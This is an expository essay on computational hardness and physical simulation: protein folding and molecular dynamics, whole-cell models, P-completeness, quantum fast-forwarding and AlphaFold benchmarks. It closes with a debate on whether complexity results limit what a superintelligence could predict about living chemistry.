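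Another objection is that physical laws usually forbid things outright instead of making them slow. Aaronson points out that the second law of thermodynamics also makes some events slow rather than impossible. The molecules of a gas will eventually all gather on one side of a box, but the expected wait grows exponentially with their number. He concedes that the two cases differ in an important way, since the second law follows from elementary statistics, while a purely mathematical proof that P equals NP would refute the NP Hardness Assumption. He therefore suggests separating the mathematical conjecture from the physical claim that no mechanism exponentially speeds up a search that ignores the structure of the problem.

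The third objection, which Aaronson considers the most interesting, is that the choice of NP seems arbitrary. Physicists could instead assume that factoring large numbers is intractable, but this would rule out quantum computers, which can factor them in polynomial time. Aaronson replies that a fast method for NP-complete problems would have far greater consequences. It could find the shortest description of almost any data, such as stock prices or the human genome, revealing patterns that people could use to make predictions. This explains why such a method would be astonishing, but it is a weaker reason to believe that the laws of physics forbid one.

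## Predicting a process by simulating it

A simulation starts from a system's present arrangement and follows its motion in small steps, which can be much easier than searching for its ground state. For example, the random-field magnet with three spins can get stuck with all its spins up. Checking the three possible flips is enough to predict that it will stay there when it is very cold.

The computation needed to simulate a system depends on how long the process lasts. If a spin glass would need exponential time to reach its ground state, simulating the whole process would take exponential time too. But NP-hardness does not prevent us from predicting what the spin glass will do in the next hour. The difficulty of that prediction depends on how much computation is needed to simulate each second.

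### The extended Church–Turing thesis

Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, the time needed to simulate a process grows only polynomially with the time the process takes. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) defines the thesis as the claim that, for any reasonable model of computation, there is a polynomial p such that a Turing machine can reproduce T steps of the model in at most p(T) steps. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), Vergis and colleagues restated the thesis in 1986 for analogue computers, which calculate with physical quantities such as voltages. They proposed that the time a digital computer needs to simulate an analogue computer is at most a polynomial function of the resources the analogue computer uses. A device that finishes quickly by using exponentially more energy is therefore not a counterexample.

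This classical form is probably false, because an ordinary computer may need exponentially many numbers to describe a quantum state. Richard Feynman suggested in a 1981 lecture that a computer built from quantum parts could avoid this problem. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed how such a machine could simulate any system whose parts interact only a few at a time.

Lloyd's method splits the simulated time into short rounds. A row of 100 spins with interactions between neighbours has 99 energy terms, each involving two spins. In each round, the quantum computer applies these terms one after another, although in the real system they all act at once. The resulting error is proportional to the square of the round's length. Halving the length of the rounds doubles their number but quarters the error in each, so the total error halves. To simulate twice as much time with the same total error, the computer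 needs four times as many rounds. With newer methods, the work grows almost in proportion to the simulated time.

These results support the quantum form of the thesis, stated in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020), that no physical system can efficiently do a calculation that a quantum computer can't do efficiently. Nobody has proved or refuted this. According to *Simulating quantum field theory with a quantum computer* (2018), if the thesis is false, our present concept of a quantum computer misses some of the computing power in the laws of nature.

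*Computing over the Reals* asks whether any "robust" physical system is hard to simulate numerically. Such a system would be useful as a computer, because small disturbances would not spoil its answers. Quantum computers are the main candidates for systems that are hard to simulate on ordinary machines. Protein folding does not appear to be such a system, because most atomic nuclei are heavy enough for Newton's laws to describe their motion well, provided the forces on them are known.

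### One millisecond of protein motion

Molecular dynamics programs simulate a protein by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms slightly, and repeating. The steps must be short because the fastest bonds, those involving hydrogen, vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁴ seconds). Programs usually hold these bonds at a fixed length and use steps of about 2 femtoseconds. One millisecond of motion then takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

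A small protein and the water around it may contain 25,000 atoms. Each atom has about 400 others within one nanometre, which makes about five million pairs. Simulating a millisecond means calculating the forces between these pairs at every step, which takes more than 10^18 pair calculations. The total is this large even though the work grows only in proportion to the simulated time.

A modern graphics card can simulate roughly one or two microseconds of such a system's motion a day, so simulating a millisecond would take between one and three years. D. E. Shaw Research builds much faster special-purpose machines called Anton. The first, completed in 2008, simulated more than 15 microseconds a day. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) described the newest version as over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer then available. Lecture slides by Sussman put its top speed at hundreds of microseconds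 a day. At 200 microseconds a day, the simulation would still run about 430 million times more slowly than the real molecule moves.

| Process | Steps of 2 femtoseconds | Time at 200 microseconds a day |
|---|---|---|
| A protein folds in 10 microseconds | 5 × 10^9 | 1.2 hours |
| A protein folds in 1 millisecond | 5 × 10^11 | 5 days |
| A protein folds in 1 second | 5 × 10^14 | 14 years |
| Half the molecules of alpha-lytic protease fold without help, in 1,800 years | 3 × 10^25 | 780 billion years |

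Shaw's group used the first Anton to test whether simulated chains fold correctly. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues reported simulations, each lasting 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond, of 12 proteins with 10 to 80 amino acids. The chains repeatedly folded and unfolded, and reached shapes close to those found in experiments. The program only moved the chains according to the forces on them, without using information about the native shapes or searching for a global minimum.

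The simulations show that, for at least some natural and modified sequences, simulating a protein's motion is enough to find its native state, even though the general problem of minimising a protein's energy is NP-hard. They do not show that simulation is practical for proteins in general, because the researchers chose proteins that fold unusually fast.

### Errors in the forces

A faster machine does not make the forces more accurate. Solving the equations for the electrons at every step would take too long, so most programs approximate the forces with a force field, a formula with adjustable constants for bonds, electric charges and the attraction between nearby atoms. The constants come from quantum calculations on small molecules and from experiments. Most force fields give each atom a fixed charge, although a real atom's electrons shift in response to its surroundings.

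In 2011, Stefano Piana, Lindorff-Larsen and David Shaw tested how the choice of force field affects a simulation by folding the same small protein, the villin headpiece, with four of them. All four gave roughly the right native structure and folding rate, but the order in which parts of the protein formed and the properties of the unfolded chain depended strongly on the force field. A simulation can therefore predict the final shape correctly and still be unreliable about how the chain reaches it.

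Some errors also have little effect on the predicted native state because it is much more stable than the alternatives. But many older force fields made disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape, far too compact. When two states have similar free energies, an error of 3 kilocalories per mole in the difference changes the predicted ratio of their populations by a factor of about 160 at room temperature. Running the simulation for longer reduces the statistical error in this ratio but does not correct the error from the force field.

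### Simulating a minimal cell

The most complete simulations of a cell are of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced to 493 genes. It is 400 nanometres across and still grows and divides. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) built a molecular model of it with more than 60,000 dissolved proteins, 503 ribosomes, 1.3 million lipids and a full chromosome.

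The model represents more than six billion atoms by 561 million beads, most of them water. Each bead stands for up to four heavier atoms and their hydrogens, which speeds up the calculation about a thousandfold. This simplification also prevents the proteins from changing their secondary structure, so they can't fold. Stevens and colleagues took most of the proteins' shapes from AlphaFold predictions. They left out single-stranded RNA and about 45% of the cell's small molecules.

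They could not yet run the model, because the standard software had difficulty with so many particles. BioExcel, a European centre for biomolecular computing, has since removed a limit on particle numbers in that software and made reading and writing files ten times faster. It reports successfully simulating a scaled-down cell for 100 nanoseconds. The real cell cycle is about 60 billion times longer. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a separate model that has half the cell's diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, and contains 7,193 proteins.

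*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) simulated the entire cell cycle by leaving out most of the atomic detail. The model tracks where molecules are and how often they react, but does not calculate the forces on their atoms. It includes copying the DNA, making RNA and proteins, metabolism, membrane growth and cell division. One graphics processor handled copying the chromosome and another handled everything else. A 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, only about 80 times as long as the living cell takes (Yates, 2026, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*).

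The simulated cycles were, on average, within two minutes of the real cycle's length. The model also reproduced the lifetimes of RNA molecules and the number of ribosomes. This was not a blind test, because the researchers repeatedly used experimental results to refine the model, and images of real cells constrained how the simulated ones grew. The simulation shows that the measured parts and rates fit together well enough to produce a working cycle, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the cell from its genome.

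The team is now testing how the cell's shape depends on its membrane. According to JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop*, changing the membrane's properties in the model can produce long filaments or cells that bud inwards instead of dividing normally. Preliminary work adds a ring of FtsZ, a protein that helps bacteria divide.

Simulating the full cycle atom by atom would take about 3 × 10^18 steps. If a machine could do each step for the whole cell in one microsecond, about the time Anton 3 takes for a small protein, the simulation would take about 100,000 years. More processors can share the work within a step, but they can't normally begin a step before the previous one has finished.

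### Growth, sandpiles and the limits of parallel computing

Aaronson points out that one processor can do anything 10^20 processors can, given 10^20 times as long. Parallel computing therefore cannot turn exponential work into polynomial work, but it can reduce the running time. Some calculations divide up well. Parallel processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

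A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P reduces to it by a translation that is fast in parallel. If any P-complete problem could be solved in a number of parallel rounds that grows only as a power of log n, then every problem in P could be. Most researchers think that some problems in P cannot be solved this quickly. A proof that predicting a process is P-complete is therefore evidence that the process has to be followed largely step by step, even though the total work is polynomial.

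Sandpile models are a simple example. In a row of sites, any site with two or more grains topples and gives one grain to each neighbour. Starting from 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, the middle site topples and leaves 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. After three more topplings, the pile comes to rest at 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, regardless of the order in which the sites topple. In three dimensions, each site has six neighbours and topples at six grains. A site with five grains topples when one more arrives, so a line of these sites can carry a signal like a wire. A site with four topples only when two more arrive, so it can act as an AND gate.

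Cristopher Moore and Martin Nilsson used this kind of construction in 1999 to prove that predicting the final state of a sandpile is P-complete in three or more dimensions. For one dimension, they found fast parallel methods and a sequential method that is faster than direct simulation. They left open the two-dimensional case, where signals can't pass each other as easily as they can in three dimensions.

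In the 1990s, Jonathan Machta and Raymond Greenlaw studied models of growth. In diffusion-limited aggregation, a model of soot and some mineral deposits, particles wander at random and stick to a growing cluster when they touch it. Predicting the cluster from a given list of random moves is P-complete. Other growth models have fast parallel methods, including one in which new particles attach at random places on the cluster's edge. Machta and Greenlaw also showed that several standard simulations of the Ising model are P-complete.

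These results are about reproducing one particular history. A different procedure might produce equally typical clusters or spin arrangements in fewer rounds. Like NP-hardness, P-completeness is a worst-case result, and the sandpile proof relies on piles deliberately arranged as a circuit.

### Fast-forwarding quantum motion

A simulation fast-forwards a system if the computation it requires grows more slowly than the time it covers. A swinging pendulum can be fast-forwarded because one formula gives its position at any time. Several theorems rule out fast-forwarding for quantum systems in general.

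*On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (2023) reviews a proof based on parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The string can be pictured as a route along two parallel tracks, marked "even" and "odd". The route changes tracks at each 1 and stays on the same track at each 0. For the string 101, a particle that starts on the even track switches to the odd track and then back, so it finishes on "even". Researchers can design a quantum system in which a particle makes this trip in a time proportional to the string's length. A quantum computer must read at least half the digits to find the parity, so it cannot simulate the trip in far fewer steps than that.

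*Lower Bounds for Unitary Property Testing with Proofs and Advice* (2024) gives a shorter argument. Two quantum systems whose energies differ by an amount proportional to 1/t behave almost identically at first but become easy to tell apart after time t. No method can detect this difference with far fewer than t uses of the energy formula, so no algorithm can simulate the systems for time t with much less than t work.

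If fast-forwarding worked for extremely long times, the saving would be much larger. *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (2016) considers a network of lines that is too large to list in full, although a computer can list the neighbours of any given point. The problem is to find the other end of a line that starts at a known point. It is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A general method for exponential fast-forwarding would let a quantum computer solve this problem in polynomial time, which most researchers think is impossible.

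These theorems concern the hardest systems in a class, and many exceptions exist. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) mentions certain magnets that a quantum computer can simulate in less than linear time. However, *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics* (2026) proves that such exceptions are rare in a broad class of systems with many parts. A system picked at random from the class has zero probability of allowing fast-forwarding at all times. For each of the others, there is some starting state and some time at which producing the system's state takes a number of operations exponential in its size, even with unlimited calculation beforehand to find the best circuit.

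Parallel computing cannot avoid this limit for every system either. The parity proof counts total operations, so it leaves open whether a quantum computer could do many of them at once. The 2023 paper on parallel fast-forwarding shows that for some systems the number of successive rounds of operations must also grow with the simulated time.

The theorems matter less for chemistry than they may seem to. *Variational Fast Forwarding for Quantum Simulation Beyond the Coherence Time* (2019) stresses that, like proofs of NP-hardness, they apply to families of systems of increasing size. They also concern the complete quantum state, whereas a chemist usually wants only a few quantities, such as a reaction rate. The water around a molecule soon destroys most of the information about its earlier motion.

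### Rates without waiting

Rate theory uses this loss of memory to avoid simulating long waits. If a molecule approaches a barrier of 30 kT about 10^8 times a second, it takes about 30 hours on average to get across, though the crossing itself may take only a microsecond. Direct simulation would need more than 10^19 steps, nearly all of them showing the molecule moving around in the same hollow. One can instead hold the molecule at a series of points along its route, measure the free energy at each, and calculate the rate from the height of the barrier.

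The method requires a good guess about the route. If the researcher has not thought of the slow motion, such as a distant loop moving out of the way, the calculated barrier may be much too low. Errors in the force field also matter more here, because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier.

Many short simulations can also replace one long one. Suppose a protein folds after an average wait of one millisecond and is equally likely to start folding at any moment. In 1,000 independent simulations of 10 microseconds each, about ten molecules should fold. The total work is the same as for a single 10-millisecond simulation, but 1,000 computers can share it. This work is easier to divide than the sandpile simulation because the researcher needs an average over many histories rather than the sequence of events in one.

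### Learned samplers of protein shapes

To estimate equilibrium averages, a program can skip simulating the motion and generate shapes with the right frequencies. Microsoft Research's BioEmu, which Sarah Lewis, Frank Noé and colleagues described in *Science* in 2025, does this with a neural network that turns random positions into a plausible protein shape in a few dozen steps. One graphics card can produce thousands of independent shapes an hour.

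The developers trained the network on known protein structures, measurements of protein stability, and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics. Anton 3 would take nearly three years to run those simulations at 200 microseconds a day, but the developers only had to use them once. The developers reported errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole in relative free energies.

BioEmu only has to work for proteins similar to those it was trained on, so it does not contradict the result that computing a partition function is NP-hard in general. It does not predict how long a protein takes to change shape. A sampler might correctly show that alpha-lytic protease is more stable unfolded, and so miss the folded form, which is the active enzyme.

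Other networks also try to learn the motion. MDGen, which Bowen Jing and colleagues presented in 2024, generates whole trajectories, but its developers tested it mainly on chains of four amino acids. For larger proteins, there are far fewer long simulations from which a program could learn rare events.

### Unknown starting conditions and chance

Even unlimited computing power would not let anyone follow a real molecule exactly. Atoms in a liquid keep colliding, and each collision magnifies small errors in their predicted positions. If an error grows by a factor of e every picosecond, an error in the sixteenth decimal place becomes as large as the quantity itself in about 37 picoseconds. At that rate, following every atom for a millisecond would require knowing the starting positions to more than 400 million decimal places. A computer could in principle handle numbers that long, but nobody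 could measure them, and quantum mechanics does not allow atoms to have positions and speeds that precise.

For folding, this usually doesn't matter, since molecules with different starting shapes reach the same native state. It matters more when there are several outcomes. A good simulation of the *Tetrahymena* ribozyme might predict that one molecule in ten folds directly into its active shape, but it couldn't predict which ones.

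Chance can also affect a whole cell, because some of its molecules exist in only a few copies. Suppose a cell has ten copies of a protein and each is equally likely to end up in either daughter. On average, one daughter gets none in one division out of 512. Thornburg and colleagues found that every simulated cell was different for reasons like this, and their model predicts how much daughter cells vary as well as how they behave on average. More computing power would make those probabilities more precise, but it would not reveal what a particular cell will do.

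Missing measurements also limit simulation, though experiments can reduce this limit. When Stevens and colleagues built their model of the minimal cell, 91 of its genes had no known function and 66 of its proteins had no known location. The composition of the cell's membrane also depends on what the cell has absorbed from its surroundings, so even a perfect simulation would need data on how the cell was grown.

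## Do these results limit what a superintelligence could predict about living chemistry?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Some writers argue that because protein folding is computationally hard, even a superintelligence could not work out the chemistry of living things without many experiments. Others reply that programs now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, so the hardness proofs can't matter much.

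### Arguments for a limit

The broadest claim comes from the investment firm Pebblebed, whose 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that hard problems are common enough in nature to limit a superintelligence just as they limit us. The essay says that "intelligence" has no technical definition but hardness does, and that a hardness result applies to every algorithm, no matter who or what devises it. Its model is cryptography, where a cipher is safe because breaking it means solving a hard problem, however clever the attacker.

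The essay is right that the results apply to every algorithm. If P and NP differ, no superintelligence has a polynomial-time method that finds the best fold of every HP chain. But nobody chose natural proteins to be hard to predict, and selection for foldability probably made them easier. Cryptographers, by contrast, choose a problem because it is hard, and draw each key at random from a set in which they believe almost every key is hard to find.

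Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, points out that modelling molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. The exact equation for the electrons is impractical to solve for more than a few of them. Even the fastest approximations, which are also the least accurate, take time proportional to N² for a system of size N.

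The benefit of a trillionfold increase in computing power depends on the method. A method that takes N² steps for a system of size N could handle systems a million times larger. One that takes N⁷ steps, like the basic form of CCSD(T), could handle systems about 50 times larger. If each extra particle doubles the work, the increase allows only 40 more particles.

Naam had made his argument by February 2014, when Hertling replied to it in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). Naam's N² figure is now out of date, because Lee and colleagues tested an accurate method whose running time grew almost linearly with the length of an alkane chain. Naam also used the figure as an analogy for the difficulty of designing more intelligent machines, which is a separate question from predicting chemistry.

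A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal made a similar argument about the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for example. titotal asked how long a computer would need to calculate it to within 1% for any new crystal. An exact description is infeasible, because describing 28 electrons on a grid with 10 points in each direction would take 10^84 numbers.

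Physicists therefore use approximations. The local density approximation (LDA), a simple form of density functional theory, treats the electrons near each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. The GW method describes the repulsion between electrons more accurately. In titotal's example, LDA takes time proportional to N³ and GW time proportional to N⁴. The example assumes a computer with 128 cores and ignores other differences between the methods.

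| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, but GW is impractical for 10,000 electrons. More time would not make either method accurate enough. LDA often gives band gaps that are too small by a factor of two or more, and even the full version of GW is off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal argues that mathematics limits how accurate any method can be in a given amount of time, so nobody can be sure that a superintelligence would find a much better approximation.

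Some limit must exist, but nobody knows where it is. The table shows how two existing methods perform and does not rule out a better one. Readers replied that protein folding had looked just as hopeless until AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict structures from data. titotal answered that success on one problem is weak evidence about another in a different field. One reader added that band gaps depend on quantum mechanics more directly than folding does, since researchers can often describe proteins with classical force fields.

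titotal also pointed out that errors accumulate when one uncertain model depends on another. If a plan depends on ten predictions in a row and each has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. This holds for any predictor whose errors are independent, but measuring the result after each step stops the errors from accumulating.

### Ways round the worst case

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replied to Naam by listing ways to avoid worst-case hardness: using a randomised method that occasionally fails, aiming for good performance on typical inputs, designing a method for one kind of input, or accepting an answer slightly short of the best. Programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. Another program solved a planning problem in 14.5 seconds by turning it into a logic puzzle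 with nearly 20 million variables.

One can also change the problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Gwern adds that computational complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed. A million times more computing power lets an N³ method handle systems 100 times larger, but if each added particle doubles the work, it allows only about 20 more particles.

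These methods differ in how useful they are for proteins. A fold whose energy is within 1% of the minimum can have the wrong shape, so an approximate minimum may not help. Methods designed for natural proteins are more promising, because those proteins are a small and unusual subset of possible chains. Changing the problem is mainly an option for designers, who can choose which protein to make.

Aaronson is more cautious in his 2017 survey of the P versus NP problem. He accepts that heuristics, or special structure in the inputs, sometimes give good enough answers. But he thinks our experience is biased, because we don't try searches we know are hopeless. He adds that many NP problems are hard even to approximate, unless P = NP.

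Aaronson writes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for an optimal solution often leads to the hard instances. Finding an enzyme that works may therefore be much easier than finding the best possible one.

In the 2017 survey, Aaronson also says that P ≠ NP would not prevent machines from surpassing people. Machines would need only "imperfect heuristics" better than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. He had already said in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the problems complexity theorists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers, so hardness gives people no advantage over machines.

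Both remarks compare machines with people, so we cannot infer from them how much of living chemistry any predictor could work out. A machine could be a far better chemist than any person and still need a laboratory to find out what a new enzyme does.

### Was protein folding predictably solvable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, says he predicted in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He reasoned that natural proteins fold reliably and that evolution found them through small changes, so sequence must relate to shape in a fairly regular way. But his 2008 claim covered only artificial proteins that a superintelligence could choose because they fold predictably, and he considered natural proteins harder. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, predicted the structures of many natural proteins.

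In a related debate, one participant suggested that folding might behave like a secure hash in the worst case. A secure hash function turns text into a string of characters, and changing one letter of the text produces an unrelated string. If proteins behaved like this, one mutation would usually produce an unrelated shape, and evolution could not improve proteins step by step. But related proteins can differ at more than half of their amino acid positions and still have the same fold. This is good evidence of regularity near natural proteins, but it does not prove that a fast method exists for predicting their shapes.

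AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out. To predict a new structure, it compares the protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other organisms. If mutations at two positions tend to occur together, this suggests that the positions are in contact, as with base pairs in RNA. AlphaFold combines many such clues into a shape without searching for the lowest energy.

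Milan Rosko agrees that AlphaFold's success was unsurprising but rejects Yudkowsky's explanation. Evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, so its success does not show that a computer can predict structures quickly or that a program can learn the relationship between sequence and shape. According to Rosko, AlphaFold works because evolution kept only a few thousand families of folds and researchers had collected a lot of data about them.

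Rosko describes this using two concepts from complexity theory, promise problems and advice. In a promise problem, an algorithm has to be right only for inputs that meet a stated condition, here roughly that evolution has kept the protein. Advice is information prepared beforehand that a fast program can use. For example, a program with a table of the best folds for every HP chain of up to 20 beads could answer at once, however long the table took to make. AlphaFold's trained parameters play a similar role.

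Rosko concludes that a program specialised for evolved proteins is bound to fail on proteins in general. One critic replied that we could extend the set of evolved proteins in many ways, and that no theorem would make a particular new protein intractable. Rosko answered that his argument depends on information, not NP-hardness. In his view, the set's members can vary without limit as it grows, and the trained parameters no longer contain enough information about them.

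Rosko is right about a fixed network that has to cover an unlimited set of proteins, but a predictor can add parameters, collect new data, or simulate a protein instead of relying on what it has learned. The search for the best fold of a chain of fixed length also can't run forever, because the chain has a finite number of shapes and a computer can eventually check them all. Rosko's claim that some cases could run forever, because a lattice model of folding can carry out any computation, therefore doesn't apply to this search.

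### Tests on unusual proteins

*PSBench* (2025) describes structure prediction for single protein chains as largely solved. Complexes of several chains are harder to predict. Programs can generate many possible structures for a complex, but choosing the best one is sometimes harder than generating them.

High average scores can be misleading if most of the test proteins resemble known ones. *Calpha* (2026) combines a general-purpose language model with SimpleFold, a program that predicts the structure. The paper measures accuracy with the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match and a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. Random chains scored about 0.14. The table compares Calpha with copying the nearest known structure, and with OpenDDE, another program, which was given only the protein's own sequence.

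| Test set | Calpha | Nearest known structure | OpenDDE, one sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench | 0.808 | not given | 0.438 |
| CASP16 | 0.635 | 0.469 | 0.368 |
| CAMEO-2025 | 0.900 | 0.844 | 0.370 |

Calpha's highest score was on CAMEO-2025, but 184 of the 200 proteins in that set had a relative in the training data, and copying the nearest structure was almost as accurate. On CASP16, copying was much less accurate and Calpha's lead over it was larger, but Calpha also scored lower. FoldBench was not an independent test because the developers had used it to guide their work. SimpleFold without the language model scored higher than Calpha on all three sets.

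OpenDDE's low scores suggest that it depends heavily on the sequences of related proteins, but other programs do well without them. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports tests on 77 natural proteins with no known relatives and 62 designed proteins. SimpleFold, which does not compare related sequences, beat AlphaFold 2 on the designed proteins. On the natural ones, it was better at local detail and about as good on other measures. However, SimpleFold uses evolutionary data indirectly, through a language model trained on natural protein sequences.

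AlphaFold 2 can also predict the shapes of designed proteins well. In *Lightweight MSA Design Advances Protein Folding From Evolutionary Embeddings* (2025), it had an average TM-score of 0.904 on a set of designed proteins, nearly all of which had no known relatives. Giving it sequences of imaginary relatives, generated by another program, raised the score to 0.940. These proteins did not evolve, so AlphaFold can predict at least some shapes beyond those of evolved proteins. But designers favour stable, regular shapes and often use AlphaFold to discard doubtful designs, so these results do not show that it could predict the shape of an arbitrary sequence.

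Proteins with more than one fold are harder to predict. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) describes BCCIP, a human protein that exists in two forms with completely different folds. AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict the β form accurately but not the other. When related proteins have different folds, AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts the fold of one for another. It also has trouble predicting the shape of pro-interleukin-18, which differs from that of the mature protein.

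A program could correctly predict the shape of a mutated protein and still miss the mutation's effect, because a mutation can stop a protein from working without changing its overall shape.

Binding predictions can also depend too much on training examples. If someone changes the amino acids that hold ATP in an enzyme so that ATP no longer binds, a program trained on similar enzymes could still place ATP in the same pocket. Predictions tend to be less reliable for structures unlike those in the training data.

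Such errors are what one would expect from programs that learn associations from familiar proteins and apply them where they no longer hold, not evidence of an NP-hard search. More varied data or more accurate physics might correct them, though nobody knows to what extent.

### Different tasks, different limits

Whether a hardness proof matters depends on what the superintelligence is trying to predict.

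| Task | What the hardness proofs cover | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of a natural protein | Wider families that include artificial chains | Proteins with several shapes or few known relatives |
| The shape of an arbitrary sequence | The ground state, in standard models | Lack of similar examples, cost of simulation |
| A new protein that the designer can choose | The best sequence for a fixed shape | Predicting how well the protein will work |
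| The course of a whole cell | Nothing, if the task is to follow the process | Size, missing measurements, chance |
| Organisms, from physics alone | No theorem about this task | Missing information, enormous computation |

For a natural protein that folds within a second, a predictor with an accurate enough force field can simulate the folding if it has no faster method. The simulation may take years, but NP-hardness is not the reason.

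Most of the roughly 10^130 possible sequences of 100 amino acids probably do not fold reliably, so an arbitrary sequence may have no single shape to predict. The correct prediction may be a changing mixture of shapes, or a tangle. If a chain encodes a large packing puzzle, its lowest-energy state may be impossible to compute in practice, but the chain will probably not reach that state either. A predictor could still work out what the chain does in its first second.

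Designing a protein is the reverse of predicting how one folds, and it can be hard even when prediction is easy, as in some models of RNA. One participant in the debate with Yudkowsky argued that nature doesn't have to solve the worst cases, but an AI system that has to design arbitrary proteins might run into them.

The reply was that evolution produced ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, without solving hard cases of any NP-hard problem, and that designing better ones should not require solving them either. This is a good argument against a general barrier to design, but it does not show that every goal is achievable, because evolution kept whatever worked and did not have to produce any particular machine.

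A designer has a similar freedom. If a program can predict only one in every 1,000 candidates with confidence, the designer can make that one and ignore the rest. A doctor who needs to know how a patient's mutation affects a particular protein can't choose an easier case. But even with a confident prediction of a protein's shape, the designer doesn't know how well it will work. Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaFold 2 cannot design a protein to perform a desired chemical function inside a cell.

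Predicting how a whole cell will behave over time is difficult because the cell has many parts, its starting conditions are unknown and some events are random. The NP-hardness proofs do not apply, because this prediction does not require finding the cell's lowest-energy state. The minimal cell JCVI-syn3A has 493 genes. If a predictor had a 99% chance of being right about each gene's product, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all of them less than 1% of the time. Some errors would make no difference to the cell, and experiments could correct others.

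Deriving organisms from physics alone would be harder still, for two reasons. The first is that the laws of physics do not determine which genomes exist on Earth. JCVI-syn3A's genome has about 543,000 bases, which take more than a million bits to record, and physics allows an enormous number of other genomes. A superintelligence with unlimited computing power might work out what kinds of organism are possible, but it could not tell which of them evolved here.

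titotal gives a simpler example. Even someone who could solve the equations for electrons exactly could not calculate the band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its impurities, temperature and pressure. For life, the missing facts include billions of years of mutations and accidents. Knowing the exact state of the early Earth would not be enough, because quantum events are random and some of them affect which mutations occur.

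The second obstacle is computation. Simulating a planet's chemistry for billions of years would be impossible in practice even if the work grew only in proportion to the time simulated. Unlimited computing power would remove this obstacle but would not supply the missing history. An organism's genome contains some of that history, but the predictor still has to work out what the genome does.

Biological data can also reduce the computation needed for prediction. Each structure in AlphaFold's training data records the result of folding that already happened in nature or in a laboratory, so the program does not have to repeat that process. A superintelligence with access to biological databases would therefore have far more information to start from than the laws of physics alone.

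### What a theorem would need to show

Gwern concludes that complexity classes show only that neither people nor AI systems are all-powerful. Establishing a real limit on AI would require a more detailed analysis of how computing resources affect performance on particular tasks. A theorem limiting what AI could predict about living chemistry would have to go beyond NP-hardness in several ways.

To limit what a superintelligence could predict about living chemistry, a hardness result would first have to show that the problem is hard for the molecules a superintelligence is likely to meet. Berger and Leighton's proof concerns chains that encode packing puzzles, and no such chain is known in any organism. Huang and Sellke's work on spin glasses comes closer because it covers typical random couplings, though only for certain kinds of algorithm. A similar theorem about random protein sequences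 would still not cover natural proteins, which are not random, or designed proteins, which people choose for their predictability.

The theorem would also have to apply at realistic sizes. A method that takes 2^n steps and one that takes 2^(n/100) steps both scale exponentially, but for a chain of 300 amino acids, the first needs about 10^90 steps and the second needs only eight. Cryptographers therefore estimate the work needed to break a key of a particular length. Trying every key of a standard 128-bit cipher, for example, takes about 10^38 attempts. No comparable estimate exists for predicting the structure of a protein with 300 amino acids.

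Finally, the theorem would have to concern an answer that someone needs to know exactly. Often, nobody needs to know the exact lowest-energy shape. If two shapes differ in free energy by only 0.1 kilocalories per mole, a protein that can move freely between them at room temperature spends about 54% of its time in one and 46% in the other, so it hardly matters which is the true minimum. Predicting a drug's effect may require only modest accuracy, which a proof about exact minima does not rule out.

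Even a theorem that met all these conditions would limit only what a predictor could calculate. A laboratory can make a chain of 100 amino acids and measure its shape, however hard that shape is to compute. Such experiments take time and materials and are impractical for billions of candidates, but they may be easier than calculation when a superintelligence needs to know about only a few proteins.
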